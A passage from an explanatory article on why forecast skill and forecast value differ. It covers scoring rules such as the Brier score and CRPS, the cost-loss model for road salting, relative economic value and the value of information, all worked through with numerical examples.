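# Why better forecasts do not always lead to better decisions: point forecasts, probabilistic forecasts and their value

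## Forecasts, scores and the value of a decision

A forecast is a statement about an event or quantity that nobody can yet observe, such as tomorrow's rain or next month's sales. Forecasters usually judge forecasts by their *skill*, which is how much closer they come to the outcomes than a simple reference forecast does. Users care about a forecast's *value*, which is whether acting on it leaves them better off. Skill and value often rise together, but they don't have to. Decision theory, the study of how to choose an action whose consequences depend on something unknown, explains why.

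The distinction is old. Nelson and Winter (1960), in *Weather Information and Economic Decisions*, put dollar values on weather information for typical business decisions, from long-run averages up to a perfect forecast. They concluded that users could gain even if forecasting skill did not improve, provided forecasters expressed what they knew in a better form. Economists were slower to take this up. Granger and Pesaran (1996), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach to Forecast Evaluation*, proposed judging forecasts by their average realised value to the decision maker. In a follow-up, *Economic and Statistical Measures of Forecast Accuracy*, they argued for tying forecast evaluation more closely to decisions, and observed that standard textbooks on economic forecasting hardly mentioned decision theory, although meteorologists still used it. Their test case was the stock market, where predicting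 returns is profitable only if the gains exceed the cost of trading.

### One number or a distribution

Suppose a traveller has to drive to an airport. A *point forecast* of the journey time gives one number, 50 minutes. A *probabilistic forecast* gives a 60% chance of 40 minutes, a 20% chance of 50, and a 20% chance of 80 because of a traffic jam. Its average is also 50 minutes, since 0.6 × 40 + 0.2 × 50 + 0.2 × 80 = 50, but only the probabilistic forecast shows the one-in-five chance that the journey will take 80 minutes.

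A probabilistic forecast can also be a single event probability (a 20% chance of a jam) or a set of quantiles. The outcome stays below the 90% quantile nine times in ten. Weather services mostly produce an *ensemble*, a set of alternative scenarios, by running a model many times from slightly different starting conditions. They vary the starting conditions because small errors in the measured state of the atmosphere grow.

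One morning's traffic cannot show whether "20%" was right, so forecasters have to check probabilities over many occasions. They look for *calibration*, which is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Of all the mornings with a stated 20% chance of a jam, about a fifth should have one. They also look for *sharpness*, which is how narrow the forecast distribution is or, for a yes/no event, how close the probabilities are to 0 or 1.

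Take 1,000 mornings with 200 jams, and three traffic services.

- Service A states 20% every morning. It is perfectly calibrated and has no sharpness at all. Meteorologists call this kind of forecast, which always gives the long-run frequency, *climatology*.
- Service B states 15% on 900 mornings, of which 135 bring a jam, and 65% on the other 100, of which 65 do. It is calibrated too, and sharper.
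- Service C takes B's probabilities and rounds them to 0% and 100%. Its forecasts are as sharp as forecasts can be and badly calibrated, because jams turn up on 135 of the mornings it had declared clear, and 35 of its 100 certain jams never happen.

The usual aim, as *A review of predictive uncertainty estimation with machine learning* (2022) puts it, is to maximise sharpness subject to calibration.

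### Scores

A score boils a long record of forecasts and outcomes down to one number. For $n$ point forecasts that miss their outcomes by $e_1,\dots,e_n$, the two most common are the mean absolute error and the root mean squared error:

$$\text{MAE}=\frac{|e_1|+\dots+|e_n|}{n}, \qquad \text{RMSE}=\sqrt{\frac{e_1^2+\dots+e_n^2}{n}}$$

RMSE gives large errors more weight than MAE does because it squares them. JWGFVR's *Forecast verification*, a reference site that meteorologists maintain, gives an example of ten temperature forecasts with an MAE of 2.8°C and an RMSE of 3.2°C. The worst forecast, which was 6°C too warm, accounts for about a fifth of the total absolute error and more than a third of the total squared error.

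The choice between squared and absolute error changes which number a forecaster should give. The mean of the distribution minimises expected squared error, and the median minimises expected absolute error. For the drive to the airport, the mean is 50 minutes and the median is 40, so two forecasters with identical knowledge could give different numbers and each do better than the other on one of the two scores.

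*Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) shows that the choice of score can rank an uninformed forecaster above an informed one. It uses 100,000 simulated forecasts of a volatile asset price. A "statistician" knew the process behind the prices and gave the true mean each day, while a "pessimist" always gave 0.05. The statistician won on squared error, 5.07 against 7.61, but the pessimist won on absolute error, 0.96 against 0.97. The pessimist also won by a wide margin on absolute percentage error, a measure used by between 44% and 52% of respondents in three business surveys that Gneiting cites. A forecaster with the statistician's knowledge who gave the median instead had an absolute error of only 0.86, so the statistician lost on that score because of the choice to report the mean. Gneiting recommends telling forecasters beforehand either how they will be scored or which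 feature of the distribution to report.

For event probabilities the standard measure is the *Brier score*, the mean squared difference between the stated probability $p_i$ and what happened, with $y_i=1$ if the event occurred and 0 if it did not:

$$\text{BS}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i-y_i)^2$$

Lower is better. Service A scores 0.160, B 0.1375 and C 0.170. These figures mean little alone, because a rare event makes a low Brier score easy to get, so forecasters convert them into a *skill score* against a reference:

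$$\text{SS}=\frac{S_{\text{forecast}}-S_{\text{reference}}}{S_{\text{perfect}}-S_{\text{reference}}}$$

Service B has a skill of 14% and service C a skill of −6%, with climatology (service A) as the reference and 0 as the perfect score.

The Brier score has a further property that makes it hard to game. If a forecaster believes the probability is $q$ and states $p$, the expected score is

$$q(1-p)^2+(1-q)p^2=(p-q)^2+q(1-q)$$

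The forecaster cannot change the last term, and the first is zero only when $p=q$, so only an honest forecast gets the best expected score. A score is a *proper scoring rule* if forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they believe, and it is *strictly proper* if no other report does as well. The absolute difference $|p-y|$ is not proper. Under it, a forecaster who believes 20% gets the best expected score by stating 0%, and service C would beat service B.

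For a whole distribution of a number, the usual strictly proper score is the *continuous ranked probability score* (CRPS). If $F(x)$ is the forecast probability that the outcome is at most $x$, and $y$ is the outcome, then

$$\text{CRPS}(F,y)=\int\left(F(x)-\mathbf{1}\{y\le x\}\right)^2dx$$

where the indicator $\mathbf{1}\{y\le x\}$ is 1 when the outcome is at most $x$ and 0 otherwise. This is the Brier score for the event "the journey takes at most $x$ minutes", added up over every $x$. For a point forecast it reduces to the absolute error, which lets forecasters compare the two kinds directly. If the stated probabilities for the airport drive are right, the full distribution has an average CRPS of 7.2 minutes. The point forecast of 50 has 12, and the best possible single number, 40, has 10.

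In the long run, the true distribution scores better than any other forecast under every strictly proper score. But Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) point out in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* that different proper scores can rank two imperfect forecasts differently, even with unlimited data. Since all real forecasts are imperfect, evaluators have to choose a score with the application in mind.

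### Three senses of "good"

Murphy (1993), in *What is a good forecast?*, distinguished three ways a forecast can be good. *Consistency* is the match between the forecast and the forecaster's own judgement. *Quality* is the match between forecasts and observations. *Value* is the benefit decision makers get from using the forecast. Proper scoring rules encourage consistency, and all the scores above measure quality.

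None of these scores measures value. JWGFVR gives the example of a forecast of clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season, which has high quality but almost no value. Conversely, a model can predict isolated thunderstorms in a region but put every one in the wrong place. It will do badly on most standard scores, but a public forecaster who has to warn the region will find it very useful. Murphy held that "forecasts possess no intrinsic value" and acquire it only by influencing users' decisions (quoted in Palmer and Richardson, 2014, *Decisions, decisions…!*).

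### The best action and what a forecast is worth

To put a number on value one needs a model of the decision. Wilks, in *Probability Forecasting, Quantitative Decision Modeling, and the Economic Value of Forecasts*, lists its parts: the available actions, the possible events, a probability for each event, and an outcome for each pairing of action and event. Write $c(a,y)$ for the cost of action $a$ when the outcome is $y$. The best action under a forecast distribution $F$ is the one with the lowest expected cost:

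$$a^*(F)=\arg\min_a\; \mathbb{E}_F\left[c(a,Y)\right]$$

Costs need not be measured in money. Someone who prefers a sure \$1,000 to a coin flip for \$2,000 is averse to risk, so their calculation should use utility instead.

Suppose the traveller assigns a loss of 1 to each minute of waiting at the airport and a loss of 200 to a missed flight. Allowing 40 minutes for the drive means missing the flight on 40% of mornings, for an expected loss of 80. Allowing 50 minutes means a 10-minute wait on 60% of mornings and a missed flight on 20%, for an expected loss of 6 + 40 = 46. If the traveller allows 80 minutes, there is a 40-minute wait on 60% of mornings, a 30-minute wait on 20%, and never a missed flight, so the expected loss is 24 + 6 = 30 and this is the best choice.

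*Decision value* is then the expected loss from the best action without the forecast, minus the expected loss when the user acts on the forecast. It is highest with *perfect information*, when the user knows the outcome before acting. A traveller who knew each morning's exact journey time would never wait or miss a flight, so no traffic forecast can be worth more than 30 minutes a trip to this traveller. Meteorologists often report *relative economic value*, which is decision value as a share of this maximum.

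A user who knows how far to trust a forecast can't lose by having it, because they can always ignore it. Losses come from taking a poorly calibrated forecast at face value. As Wilks stresses, a forecast has positive value only if it sometimes changes what the user does.

### When one number is enough

Some decisions don't require the full distribution. If the cost of every action is linear in the outcome, for example, so that $c(a,y)=\alpha_a+\beta_a y$, the expected cost is $\alpha_a+\beta_a\mathbb{E}[Y]$, which depends only on the mean. Suppose the traveller has no flight to catch and is choosing between a taxi at \$1 a minute and a shuttle at a flat \$45. The mean journey time is 50 minutes, so the taxi costs \$50 on average and the shuttle is the better choice, however the journey times spread around their mean. A traveller who was given the median of 40 minutes instead would expect the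 taxi to cost \$40 and wrongly choose it.

The other kind has a cost equal to the squared gap between action and outcome. Here

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(a-Y)^2\right]=(a-\mu)^2+\sigma^2$$

where $\mu$ is the mean and $\sigma^2$ the variance. The best action is $a=\mu$, and the variance is a cost that no choice of action can remove. In this case skill and value move in lockstep. *Learning to Interpret Forecasts* (2026) builds a model of a forecasting market on exactly this cost. A customer with stakes $\gamma$ pays $\gamma$ times the squared gap, so a forecast that cuts the expected squared error by $z$ is worth $\gamma z$ to that customer.

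Economists call this situation *certainty equivalence*, because the user can treat the mean as if it were certain. This is convenient, but it holds only in rather special cases. Granger and Machina (2006), in *Forecasting and Decision Theory*, showed that squared-error loss implies highly restrictive and not very realistic preferences. Diebold (2014) notes that forecasting first and deciding afterwards is no longer justified when errors in one direction are worse than errors in the other, but allows that it may still be an acceptable approximation in some of those cases.

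The flight is one of the cases where it fails. Arriving ten minutes early counts as a loss of 10 minutes, and arriving ten minutes late counts as a loss of 200. A traveller who treats the mean of 50 minutes as certain allows 50 minutes and loses 46 on average, while one who uses the whole distribution allows 80 and loses 30 on average. The difference of 16 minutes is the *expected value of including uncertainty*, a measure that Max Henrion introduced in a 1982 doctoral thesis. It compares two ways of using the same knowledge, whereas decision value compares having a forecast with not having it. The expected value of including uncertainty is zero for the taxi and for the squared gap.

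### Errors that change an action

A traveller can now use the three traffic services to decide how much time to allow for catching a flight. Allowing 80 minutes instead of 50 adds 30 minutes of waiting on a clear morning and saves 200 on a jammed one. The longer allowance is therefore the better choice when the probability of a jam $p$ satisfies $200p>30(1-p)$, or is above about 13%. A second traveller can catch a later flight and counts a missed one as only 100 minutes, so the threshold is about 23%. Without a daily forecast, the first traveller allows 80 minutes every morning and the second allows 50. The table assumes that both act on each service's forecast as stated, and that clear mornings keep their three-to-one split between 40 and 50 minutes.

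| Forecast of a jam | Brier score | Skill | Value to first traveller (minutes a trip) | Value to second traveller (minutes a trip) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 20% every morning | 0.160 | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| B: 15% or 65% | 0.1375 | 14% | 0 | 5.45 |
| C: 0% or 100% | 0.170 | −6% | −4.05 | 5.45 |
| Always right about jams | 0 | 100% | 24 | 20 |

Service B has skill but is worthless to the first traveller, because 15% and 65% are both above that traveller's threshold of 13%, so the best allowance never changes. Service C scores worse than climatology and leaves the first traveller about four minutes a trip worse off, but it serves the second exactly as well as B does because its rounding happens to fall on the right side of that traveller's threshold. Wilks makes the general point that a forecaster who issues yes/no forecasts of this sort is in effect making the decision without knowing the circumstances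 of the people who will bear the consequences.

The Brier score measures value in a precise sense, as an average over users. A user's choice between protecting and not protecting depends on one ratio, the cost of protection divided by the loss it would avoid. Gneiting and Raftery (2004), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, explain that a proper score for a yes/no event amounts to a weighted average over users with different values of this ratio, and that the Brier score weights all of them equally. A better Brier score therefore means that forecasts are more valuable on average to a hypothetical population whose ratios are spread evenly from 0 to 1. But each actual user has a single ratio, and Service B helps only those whose ratio lies between 15% and 65%.

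Scores can also depend on distinctions that no user cares about. *Can we create a ‘race to the top’ for weather forecasts* (2026) describes a model that rules out a dry spell and is correct because 5.1 mm of rain fell in the ten days in question. The model may score very well, though a farmer would hardly notice the difference between 5.1 mm and 4.9 mm. Raeth and Ludwig (2025) found in *Forecast Skill Is Not Decision Skill* that the rankings of real weather models can change even between decision tasks that look alike.

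A forecast's score counts every error, but its value depends only on the errors that change what somebody does. How much a better score is worth, if anything, therefore depends on a particular user's actions and costs. The simplest decision involves two actions and one event, as when road crews decide on a cold evening whether to spread salt.

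## Whether to salt an icy road

A salting crew has to leave its depot in the evening, before anybody knows whether the road will freeze. Salting costs the road authority $C$ each night the crew goes out. If the authority does nothing and ice forms, accidents and delays cause a loss $L$. Meteorologists call this the *cost-loss model*. Richardson's *Predictability and economic value* cites a 1922 paper by Anders Ångström as an early source.

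| | Ice | No ice |
|---|---|---|
| Salt | $C$ | $C$ |
| Do not salt | $L$ | 0 |

If the probability of ice is $p$, leaving the road alone costs $pL$ on average, and salting costs $C$ for certain. Salting is the cheaper choice when

$$C<pL, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p>\frac{C}{L}$$

The fraction on the right is the authority's *cost-loss ratio*. Richardson takes a figure of 0.125 for winter road gritting from a 2001 paper by Thornes and Stephenson. A salting run that costs \$10,000 and prevents a loss of \$80,000 would have this ratio, and the authority should then salt whenever the probability of ice is above 12.5%. On nights just above the threshold, about seven runs in eight will turn out to be unnecessary, but one prevented loss covers the cost of all eight.

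Salt doesn't prevent every accident, so $L$ has to be the part of the loss that salting would avoid. Suppose an icy night costs \$100,000 on an unsalted road and \$20,000 on a salted one, plus \$10,000 for the salt. Salting then wastes \$10,000 if there is no ice and saves \$70,000 if there is. The threshold is the waste divided by the sum of the waste and the saving, or 10/80, which is 0.125 again. Richardson shows that the same formula works with utilities in place of money, and that a risk-averse authority will act at a lower probability.

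### Relative economic value and the value diagram

If the authority has no forecast and knows only that ice forms on a fraction $o$ of nights, it can salt every night at a cost of $C$ or never salt and lose $oL$ on average. It will pick the cheaper of the two. With perfect information it would salt only on the icy nights, at an average cost of $oC$. This gives a formula for relative economic value (REV):

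$$\text{REV}=\frac{E_{\text{clim}}-E_{\text{forecast}}}{E_{\text{clim}}-E_{\text{perfect}}}, \qquad E_{\text{clim}}=\min(C,oL), \qquad E_{\text{perfect}}=oC$$

With the costs above, in a winter of 100 nights, 20 of them icy, salting every night costs \$1,000,000 and never salting costs \$1,600,000. With perfect information, the road would be salted only on the icy nights, at a cost of \$200,000. A forecast can therefore save at most \$800,000 compared with salting every night. One that reduces the cost to \$680,000 saves \$320,000, which is an REV of 40%.

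The forecast's own expense depends on two kinds of success. Let the hit rate $H$ be the share of icy nights on which the authority salts, and the false alarm rate $F$ the share of ice-free nights on which it salts. Write $\alpha$ for $C/L$. Ben Bouallègue, Pinson and Friederichs (2018), in *Quantile forecast discrimination ability and value*, give the result in two branches:

$$\text{REV}=\begin{cases}(1-F)-\dfrac{o}{1-o}\,\dfrac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}\,(1-H) & \text{if } \alpha<o\\[2ex] H-\dfrac{1-o}{o}\,\dfrac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\,F & \text{if } \alpha\ge o\end{cases}$$

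In the upper branch, salt is cheap, and without a forecast the authority would salt every night. It gains from the salting runs that the forecast allows it to skip, minus a penalty for icy nights the forecast fails to predict. In the lower branch, salt is expensive, and without a forecast the authority would never use it. It gains from salting on the icy nights that the forecast correctly predicts, minus a penalty for false alarms.

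A *value diagram* plots REV against the cost-loss ratio for one event and one forecast. The curve for a yes/no forecast looks like a tent. It peaks at $\alpha=o$, where always salting and never salting cost the same on average, so knowing the long-run frequency helps the authority least. The height of the peak is $H-F$, which meteorologists also use as a skill score (the Peirce or Kuipers score). The curve falls on either side and can drop below zero. When salt is very cheap, one missed icy night costs more than many avoided salting runs save, and when salt is very expensive, a few false alarms cancel the benefit.

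Richardson plots such a curve for the winter of 2001–02, using single five-day forecasts from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) of whether more than 1 mm of rain would fall in a day. Users with a ratio near 0.3 got up to 40% of the value of perfect forecasts, while those with a ratio below 0.2 or above 0.6 got no value.

The model uses a fixed $L$, although damage may build up over several bad nights in a row. *Assessing the real-world economic value of weather forecasts under compounding extremes* finds that estimates of value are highly sensitive to how this buildup is treated. The model's users also know exactly how good the forecast is. *What is the true value of forecasts?* replaces them with users who learn by trial and error, and finds that they achieve a lower REV. The difference is largest for users with intermediate cost-loss ratios and for forecasts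 of intermediate skill.

### Why a yes-or-no forecast suits only some users

Suppose a forecaster expects a minimum road temperature of +2°C, with a typical error of 2°C either way. If the errors follow a bell curve, the probability that the temperature will fall to freezing or below is about 16%. The authority with a threshold of 12.5% should therefore salt the road, but it will not do so if the bulletin gives only "+2°C" or "no ice".

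Any yes/no forecast has a probability threshold built into it, whether or not the forecaster chose it. Someone who announces ice whenever the median temperature is at or below freezing has set the threshold at 50% for everybody. If the forecast gives a probability instead, each user can apply their own threshold. A quantile works as well, provided it is the right one for the user. Ben Bouallègue and colleagues show that comparing a probability with $\alpha$ is equivalent to comparing a particular quantile with the event threshold. In this case the authority should salt when the 12.5% quantile of the road temperature is at or below 0°C.

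A forecast can be worthless to a user who acts at the wrong probability threshold. Richardson, in *Obtaining economic value from the EPS*, studied ECMWF's ensemble forecasts of unusually warm air over Europe six days ahead. A user with a cost-loss ratio of 0.1 who acted when the probability was 10% or more got 40% of the value of perfect information. The same user got no value from the same forecasts when acting only at probabilities above 50%.

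This is largely why ensembles do well against single forecasts. Richardson (2000), in *Skill and relative economic value of the ECMWF ensemble prediction system*, found that probabilities from ECMWF's ensemble were worth more than a single forecast from the same model. For many users, they were worth more even than a single forecast made closer to the event. Richardson judged the benefit equivalent to many years' development of the model and the system that feeds it observations.

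That comparison favored the ensemble, since running a model 50 times takes far more computing than running it once. NOAA, the US weather agency, describes a stricter comparison by Zhu and colleagues (2002) on its page *Economic Value of Weather Forecasts*. They compared a 14-member ensemble with a single forecast at about twice the horizontal resolution, so that both used similar amounts of computing. The event being forecast was the height of a pressure surface in the middle of the atmosphere falling into one of ten equally likely ranges.

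One day ahead, most users did better with the ensemble than with the single forecast, but those with cost-loss ratios between 0.2 and 0.5 did not. From three days ahead, every user did better with the ensemble. The ratio of 0.125 mentioned earlier is below the 0.2 to 0.5 range, which is mildly encouraging for road crews who use an ensemble. But pressure heights over a hemisphere are a poor proxy for ice on a particular bridge a few hours from now, where fine detail may matter more.

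A single forecast can be given probabilities too, by using past errors to work out how often ice follows a forecast of +2°C. NOAA accepts that this would help, and Palmer and Richardson report that it does, but that ECMWF's ensemble was still better in the medium range. Past errors show how uncertain forecasts are on average, while the spread of an ensemble can also show that tonight is harder to predict than last night. A single forecast with good statistics therefore offers only one of the ensemble's two advantages, the freedom to choose a threshold.

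### Two ice forecasts

Two calibrated forecasts can be useful to entirely different people. Suppose again that ice forms on 20% of nights.

- Forecast A gives a 70% probability of ice on a fifth of nights and 7.5% on the rest.
- Forecast B gives 40% on half the nights and 0% on the other half.

Both average to 20%, as they must. For a calibrated forecast the expected Brier score on a night with probability $p$ is $p(1-p)$, so

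$$\text{BS}_A=0.2\times0.21+0.8\times0.069375=0.0975, \qquad \text{BS}_B=0.5\times0.24=0.12$$

Climatology has a Brier score of 0.16. Measured against that, A has a skill of 39% and B has 25%, so a weather service that judged its products by Brier score would choose A.

An authority with a cost-loss ratio of 0.05 and $L=1$ salts every night if it has no forecast, and pays 0.05 a night. With perfect information it would salt only on icy nights and pay an average of 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01. Both of A's probabilities are above 5%, so the authority still salts every night and A is worth nothing to it. With B it can skip salting on half the nights without missing any ice, which brings the average down to 0.025. The REV of B is (0.05 − 0.025)/(0.05 − 0.01) = 0.625.

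An authority with a ratio of 0.5 would never salt without a forecast, and would lose an average of 0.2 a night. With perfect information, its average cost would be 0.1. B's higher probability, 40%, is too low to make it salt, so B is worthless to it. With A, it salts on a fifth of nights at an average cost of 0.1 and loses another 0.8 × 0.075 = 0.06 to ice on the other nights, for a total of 0.16. The REV of A is therefore (0.2 − 0.16)/(0.2 − 0.1) = 0.4.

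| Cost-loss ratio | REV of A | REV of B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0 | 0.625 |
| 0.125 | 0.40 | 0.625 |
| 0.20 | 0.625 | 0.625 |
| 0.30 | 0.57 | 0.36 |
| 0.50 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 0.70 | 0 | 0 |

The two curves meet at 0.2, the long-run frequency of ice. Users with a ratio below that prefer B because it identifies nights on which they can safely do nothing, while users above it prefer A because it identifies nights on which ice is likely enough to justify the expense. The gritting ratio is 0.125, so B is better for the authority, reducing its bill over the winter of 100 nights to \$500,000, compared with \$680,000 with A.

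If an authority received A only as "ice" or "no ice", with "ice" standing for the 70% nights, it could do worse than with no forecast. At a ratio of 0.05, following A in this form would cost 0.07 a night, compared with 0.05 without a forecast, for an REV of −0.5. Given the probabilities, the authority would also have salted on the "no ice" nights, because their 7.5% chance of ice exceeds the ratio.

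### What the Brier score and CRPS average over

A short calculation shows why the Brier score measures average value to users whose cost-loss ratios are evenly spread. Suppose road authorities have ratios spread evenly from 0 to 1, all with $L=1$, and all follow the forecast as stated. If tonight's probability is $p$, only those with a ratio below $p$ salt. We then add up each authority's expense beyond what it would have paid with perfect information.

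If ice forms, every authority should have salted. Those that did have no extra expense. An authority that did not salt loses 1 when it could have paid $\alpha$, an extra expense of $1-\alpha$. Added up over all ratios above $p$, this comes to

$$\int_p^1(1-\alpha)\,d\alpha=\frac{(1-p)^2}{2}$$

If no ice forms, nobody should have salted, and every authority that did has wasted $\alpha$:

$$\int_0^p\alpha\,d\alpha=\frac{p^2}{2}$$

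With $y=1$ for ice and $y=0$ for no ice, both results equal $(p-y)^2/2$. The average extra expense over many nights is therefore half the Brier score. The derivation doesn't assume that forecasts are calibrated, so the result also covers losses to users who trust badly calibrated ones.

In the example, the average extra expense is 0.08 with climatology, 0.04875 with A and 0.06 with B. A therefore removes 39% of the extra expense with climatology and B removes 25%, and these percentages equal their Brier skill scores. Palmer and Richardson trace this connection to a 1966 paper by Murphy. They describe the Brier skill score as the average economic value over all cost-loss ratios, which is right if one divides the total saving by the total possible saving, as Ben Bouallègue and colleagues do. The average height of the curve in a value diagram is lower, at about 26% for A and 19% for B. REV is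 a share of each user's own possible saving, so a plain average gives users with almost nothing to gain the same weight as those with a lot to gain.

The CRPS adds up Brier scores over every threshold, so half the CRPS is the extra expense summed over evenly spread users at each threshold and then over all thresholds. For the road, these would include users who care whether the surface falls below 0°C, others who care about −10°C, and others who care about +15°C. Thresholds that outcomes cross about half the time carry the most weight in the resulting skill score, because there is more uncertainty to remove.

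ECMWF uses this to explain one of its headline scores to the public. In Palmer and Richardson's illustration, if perfect forecasts would save the European economy €100 billion, forecasts with a CRPS skill of 0.2 would save €20 billion. They report that this measure of value had doubled over 15 years. Richardson reports in *Evaluation of ensemble forecasts* that ECMWF's temperature forecasts for nine to ten days ahead are now as skilful as those for four to five days ahead were in the late 1990s.

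This is a strong reason for a forecasting centre with many unknown customers to prefer the CRPS to a score with no link to decisions. A road authority, however, has only one ratio and one important threshold. The CRPS could improve solely because forecasts for warm afternoons got better, which would not change what the authority spends on salt.

### Whether real users are evenly spread

Cost-loss ratios are probably not spread evenly between 0 and 1. Besides the figure for road gritting, Richardson lists ratios of 0.03 for drying raisins, 0.02 to 0.05 for protecting orchards and 0.01 to 0.12 for loading extra fuel on aircraft. All of them are in the bottom eighth of the range. A plausible economic reason is that people tend to buy protection when it is cheap compared with the loss it prevents, but four activities are too few to establish the overall distribution. *The economic value of weather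 forecasts* reviews 175 journal articles and finds that most rely on theoretical models, and that estimates differ by several orders of magnitude even within one subsector.

If low ratios are typical, the Brier score can rank the wrong forecast higher. Suppose the road authorities' ratios are spread evenly between 0 and 0.2 instead of between 0 and 1. A still delivers 39% of the total possible saving, but B now delivers 62.5%. Putting a weight $w(\alpha)$ inside the two integrals above adapts the score to these authorities and keeps it proper, but someone has to choose the weights. The ordinary Brier score looks neutral only because it weights all ratios equally.

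Another common measure, the ROC skill score, takes the area under a graph of the hit rate against the false alarm rate as the user's threshold varies, and rescales it so that a useless forecast scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1. A and B both score 0.625. The ROC and Brier skill scores can disagree much more on real forecasts. Richardson found that ECMWF's ensemble forecasts of large departures from normal in the upper-air pressure pattern in spring 2002 had a ROC skill above 40% at all ranges up to ten days, but no Brier skill after day eight.

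The disagreement is particularly wide for rare events. Rainfall above 20 mm in a day occurred in only 2% of Richardson's cases, and five-day forecasts of it had a Brier skill of 0.06 and a ROC skill of 0.65. Their REV still peaked at about 0.6, but almost all of the value went to users with very low cost-loss ratios. Richardson suggests reading the Brier skill as a lower bound on value and the ROC skill as an upper bound. This is a sensible rule of thumb for a population with mostly low ratios, but it is not guaranteed to hold for an individual user.

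The assumed population of users also affects how large an ensemble a weather service should run. Going from 10 to 50 members makes little difference to standard skill scores, but Richardson (2000) found substantial benefits for a range of users. One reason is that the lowest probability above zero that ten members can give without further processing is 10%, which is too coarse for someone who needs to distinguish 2% from 6%. In an idealised calculation, Richardson found that the Brier skill gained little beyond 30 to 50 members. For an event with a 1% frequency and users concentrated at low ratios, several hundred members could still bring benefits.

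### When one forecast is better for everybody

Weights are unnecessary if one forecast is at least as valuable as another to every possible user. The statistician David Blackwell worked out the condition for this in the early 1950s. Forecast X is *sufficient* for forecast Y if somebody who sees only X could produce a forecast with the same statistical properties as Y, by merging some of X's categories or adding random noise. Any user of X could do this and then act as a user of Y would, so X can't be worth less than Y to anyone. Blackwell also proved the converse, that if X is worth at least as much as Y in every decision, X must be sufficient for Y.

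Suppose a forecaster learns to split A's 7.5% nights into two equal groups, one with a 15% probability of ice and one with 0%. The refined forecast gives 70% on a fifth of nights, 15% on two fifths and 0% on two fifths. It is sufficient for A, because anyone can recover A by treating the two new groups as one, so nobody loses from the change. For an authority with a ratio of 0.125, the REV rises from 0.4 to 0.5. An authority with a ratio of 0.5 gains nothing because it still salts on the same nights.

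Neither A nor B is sufficient for the other. Merging A's forecasts or adding noise to them can't produce a forecast that rules out ice on half the nights, because even A's safest nights carry some risk of ice. B can't yield a set of nights on which ice is 70% likely, because its highest probability is 40%. When neither of two forecasts is sufficient for the other, there is always some user who prefers the first and another who prefers the second.

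Ehrendorfer and Murphy (1988), in *Comparative Evaluation of Weather Forecasting Systems*, found that a lead in accuracy, as measured by mean squared error for instance, is enough to establish sufficiency, however large the lead, only if the better system's accuracy is above some relatively high critical value.

Murphy and Ehrendorfer (1987) had already shown that, in the cost-loss model, equally accurate forecasts can have a range of values. The ice example gives an idea of how wide that range can be if we take all calibrated forecasts with A's Brier score of 0.0975 and an authority with a cost-loss ratio of 0.125.

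- The most valuable of them gives about 51% on 39 nights in 100 and 0% on the other 61. The authority salts on 39 nights and never misses any ice, for an REV of 76%.
- The least valuable gives 100% on about 9 nights, 12.5% on 89 and 0% on 2. The certain nights are impressive but useless to this authority, which would have salted anyway. On the 89 nights it is exactly indifferent. The forecast saves it two salting runs, for an REV of 2.5%.

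Replacing B with the second of these would improve the weather service's Brier score from 0.12 to 0.0975 but reduce the authority's REV from 62.5% to 2.5%. Both forecasts are perfectly calibrated, but the new one is more certain about nights when the authority already knew what to do. *On the Nature of the Nonexistence of Ordinal Relationships* (1977) reached a similar conclusion for a fruit grower who chooses among three levels of frost protection.

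The underlying problem is that forecast quality has several dimensions. Even for a yes/no forecast, it takes two numbers, $H$ and $F$, to determine the value to every user, and the Brier score combines them into one. Murphy later wrote that the relationship between quality and value is inherently nonlinear, and that value may even fall as quality rises unless evaluators take all these dimensions into account.

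### When a little information is worth nothing

Sufficiency guarantees that a refined forecast is worth no less than the original, but a small refinement may add no value. Radner and Stiglitz (1984) gave conditions under which the first small amount of information has a marginal value of zero.

A forecast could give a probability of $20\%+d$ on half the nights and $20\%-d$ on the other half. At $d=0$ this is climatology, and at $d=20\%$ it is forecast B. Increasing $d$ makes the forecast more informative for every user in Blackwell's sense. Yet the authority with a ratio of 0.125 gains nothing until the lower probability falls below 12.5%, at $d=7.5\%$, where the Brier skill is already 3.5%. Beyond that point the REV rises linearly, to 37.5% at $d=15\%$ and 62.5% at $d=20\%$.

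The same thing happens, less abruptly, when users can adjust their actions by small degrees. Let $v(p)$ be the lowest expected cost a user can achieve when the probability is $p$. The saving from the forecast is

$$v(o)-\frac{v(o+d)+v(o-d)}{2}\approx-\frac{v''(o)}{2}\,d^2$$

if $v$ is smooth near $o$. The effects of $+d$ and $-d$ cancel to first order, and what remains is proportional to $d^2$. Halving a small $d$ therefore cuts the saving to a quarter. Information can't have a negative value to someone who uses it properly, so unless it is always useless, its value must rise faster at some later point. *Increasing Returns in the Value of Information* draws exactly this implication from Radner and Stiglitz's result. If the price of a forecast rises steadily with $d$, a user may do best to buy a good forecast or none at all.

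This result depends on two conditions. First, the user's best cost must change smoothly with the forecast probability around the long-run frequency. This fails for an authority whose cost-loss ratio is exactly 0.2. Always salting and never salting cost that authority the same, so any shift in the probability is enough to decide between them, and even a tiny $d$ has value. Second, all the forecast probabilities must stay close to the long-run frequency. A service that gives no forecast on 99 nights out of 100 and a perfect one on the hundredth supplies little information on average, but it gives every user 1% of the possible saving, and doubling the number of perfect nights doubles the saving.

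Economists have since argued about how common these conditions are. *Another Look at the Radner-Stiglitz Nonconcavity in the Value of Information* (Chade and Schlee, 2001) points out that the original theorem assumes a finite number of states and signals, which rules out most economic analyses of how much information to acquire. The paper gives conditions for a more general setting. *A tight sufficient condition for Radner-Stiglitz nonconcavity in the value of information* (De Lara and Gilotte, 2007) gives a condition that depends only on how the information changes near zero, not on the user's preferences.

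Whether information has diminishing returns also depends on how one measures the amount of information. Whitmeyer (2024), in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*, shows that one natural measure gives diminishing returns throughout, while another almost never does. The choice of measure does not change the road authority's practical problem. If a forecast moves the probability of ice from 20% to 18% or 22%, the authority will still send the same lorries to the same roads.

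## How much stock to order

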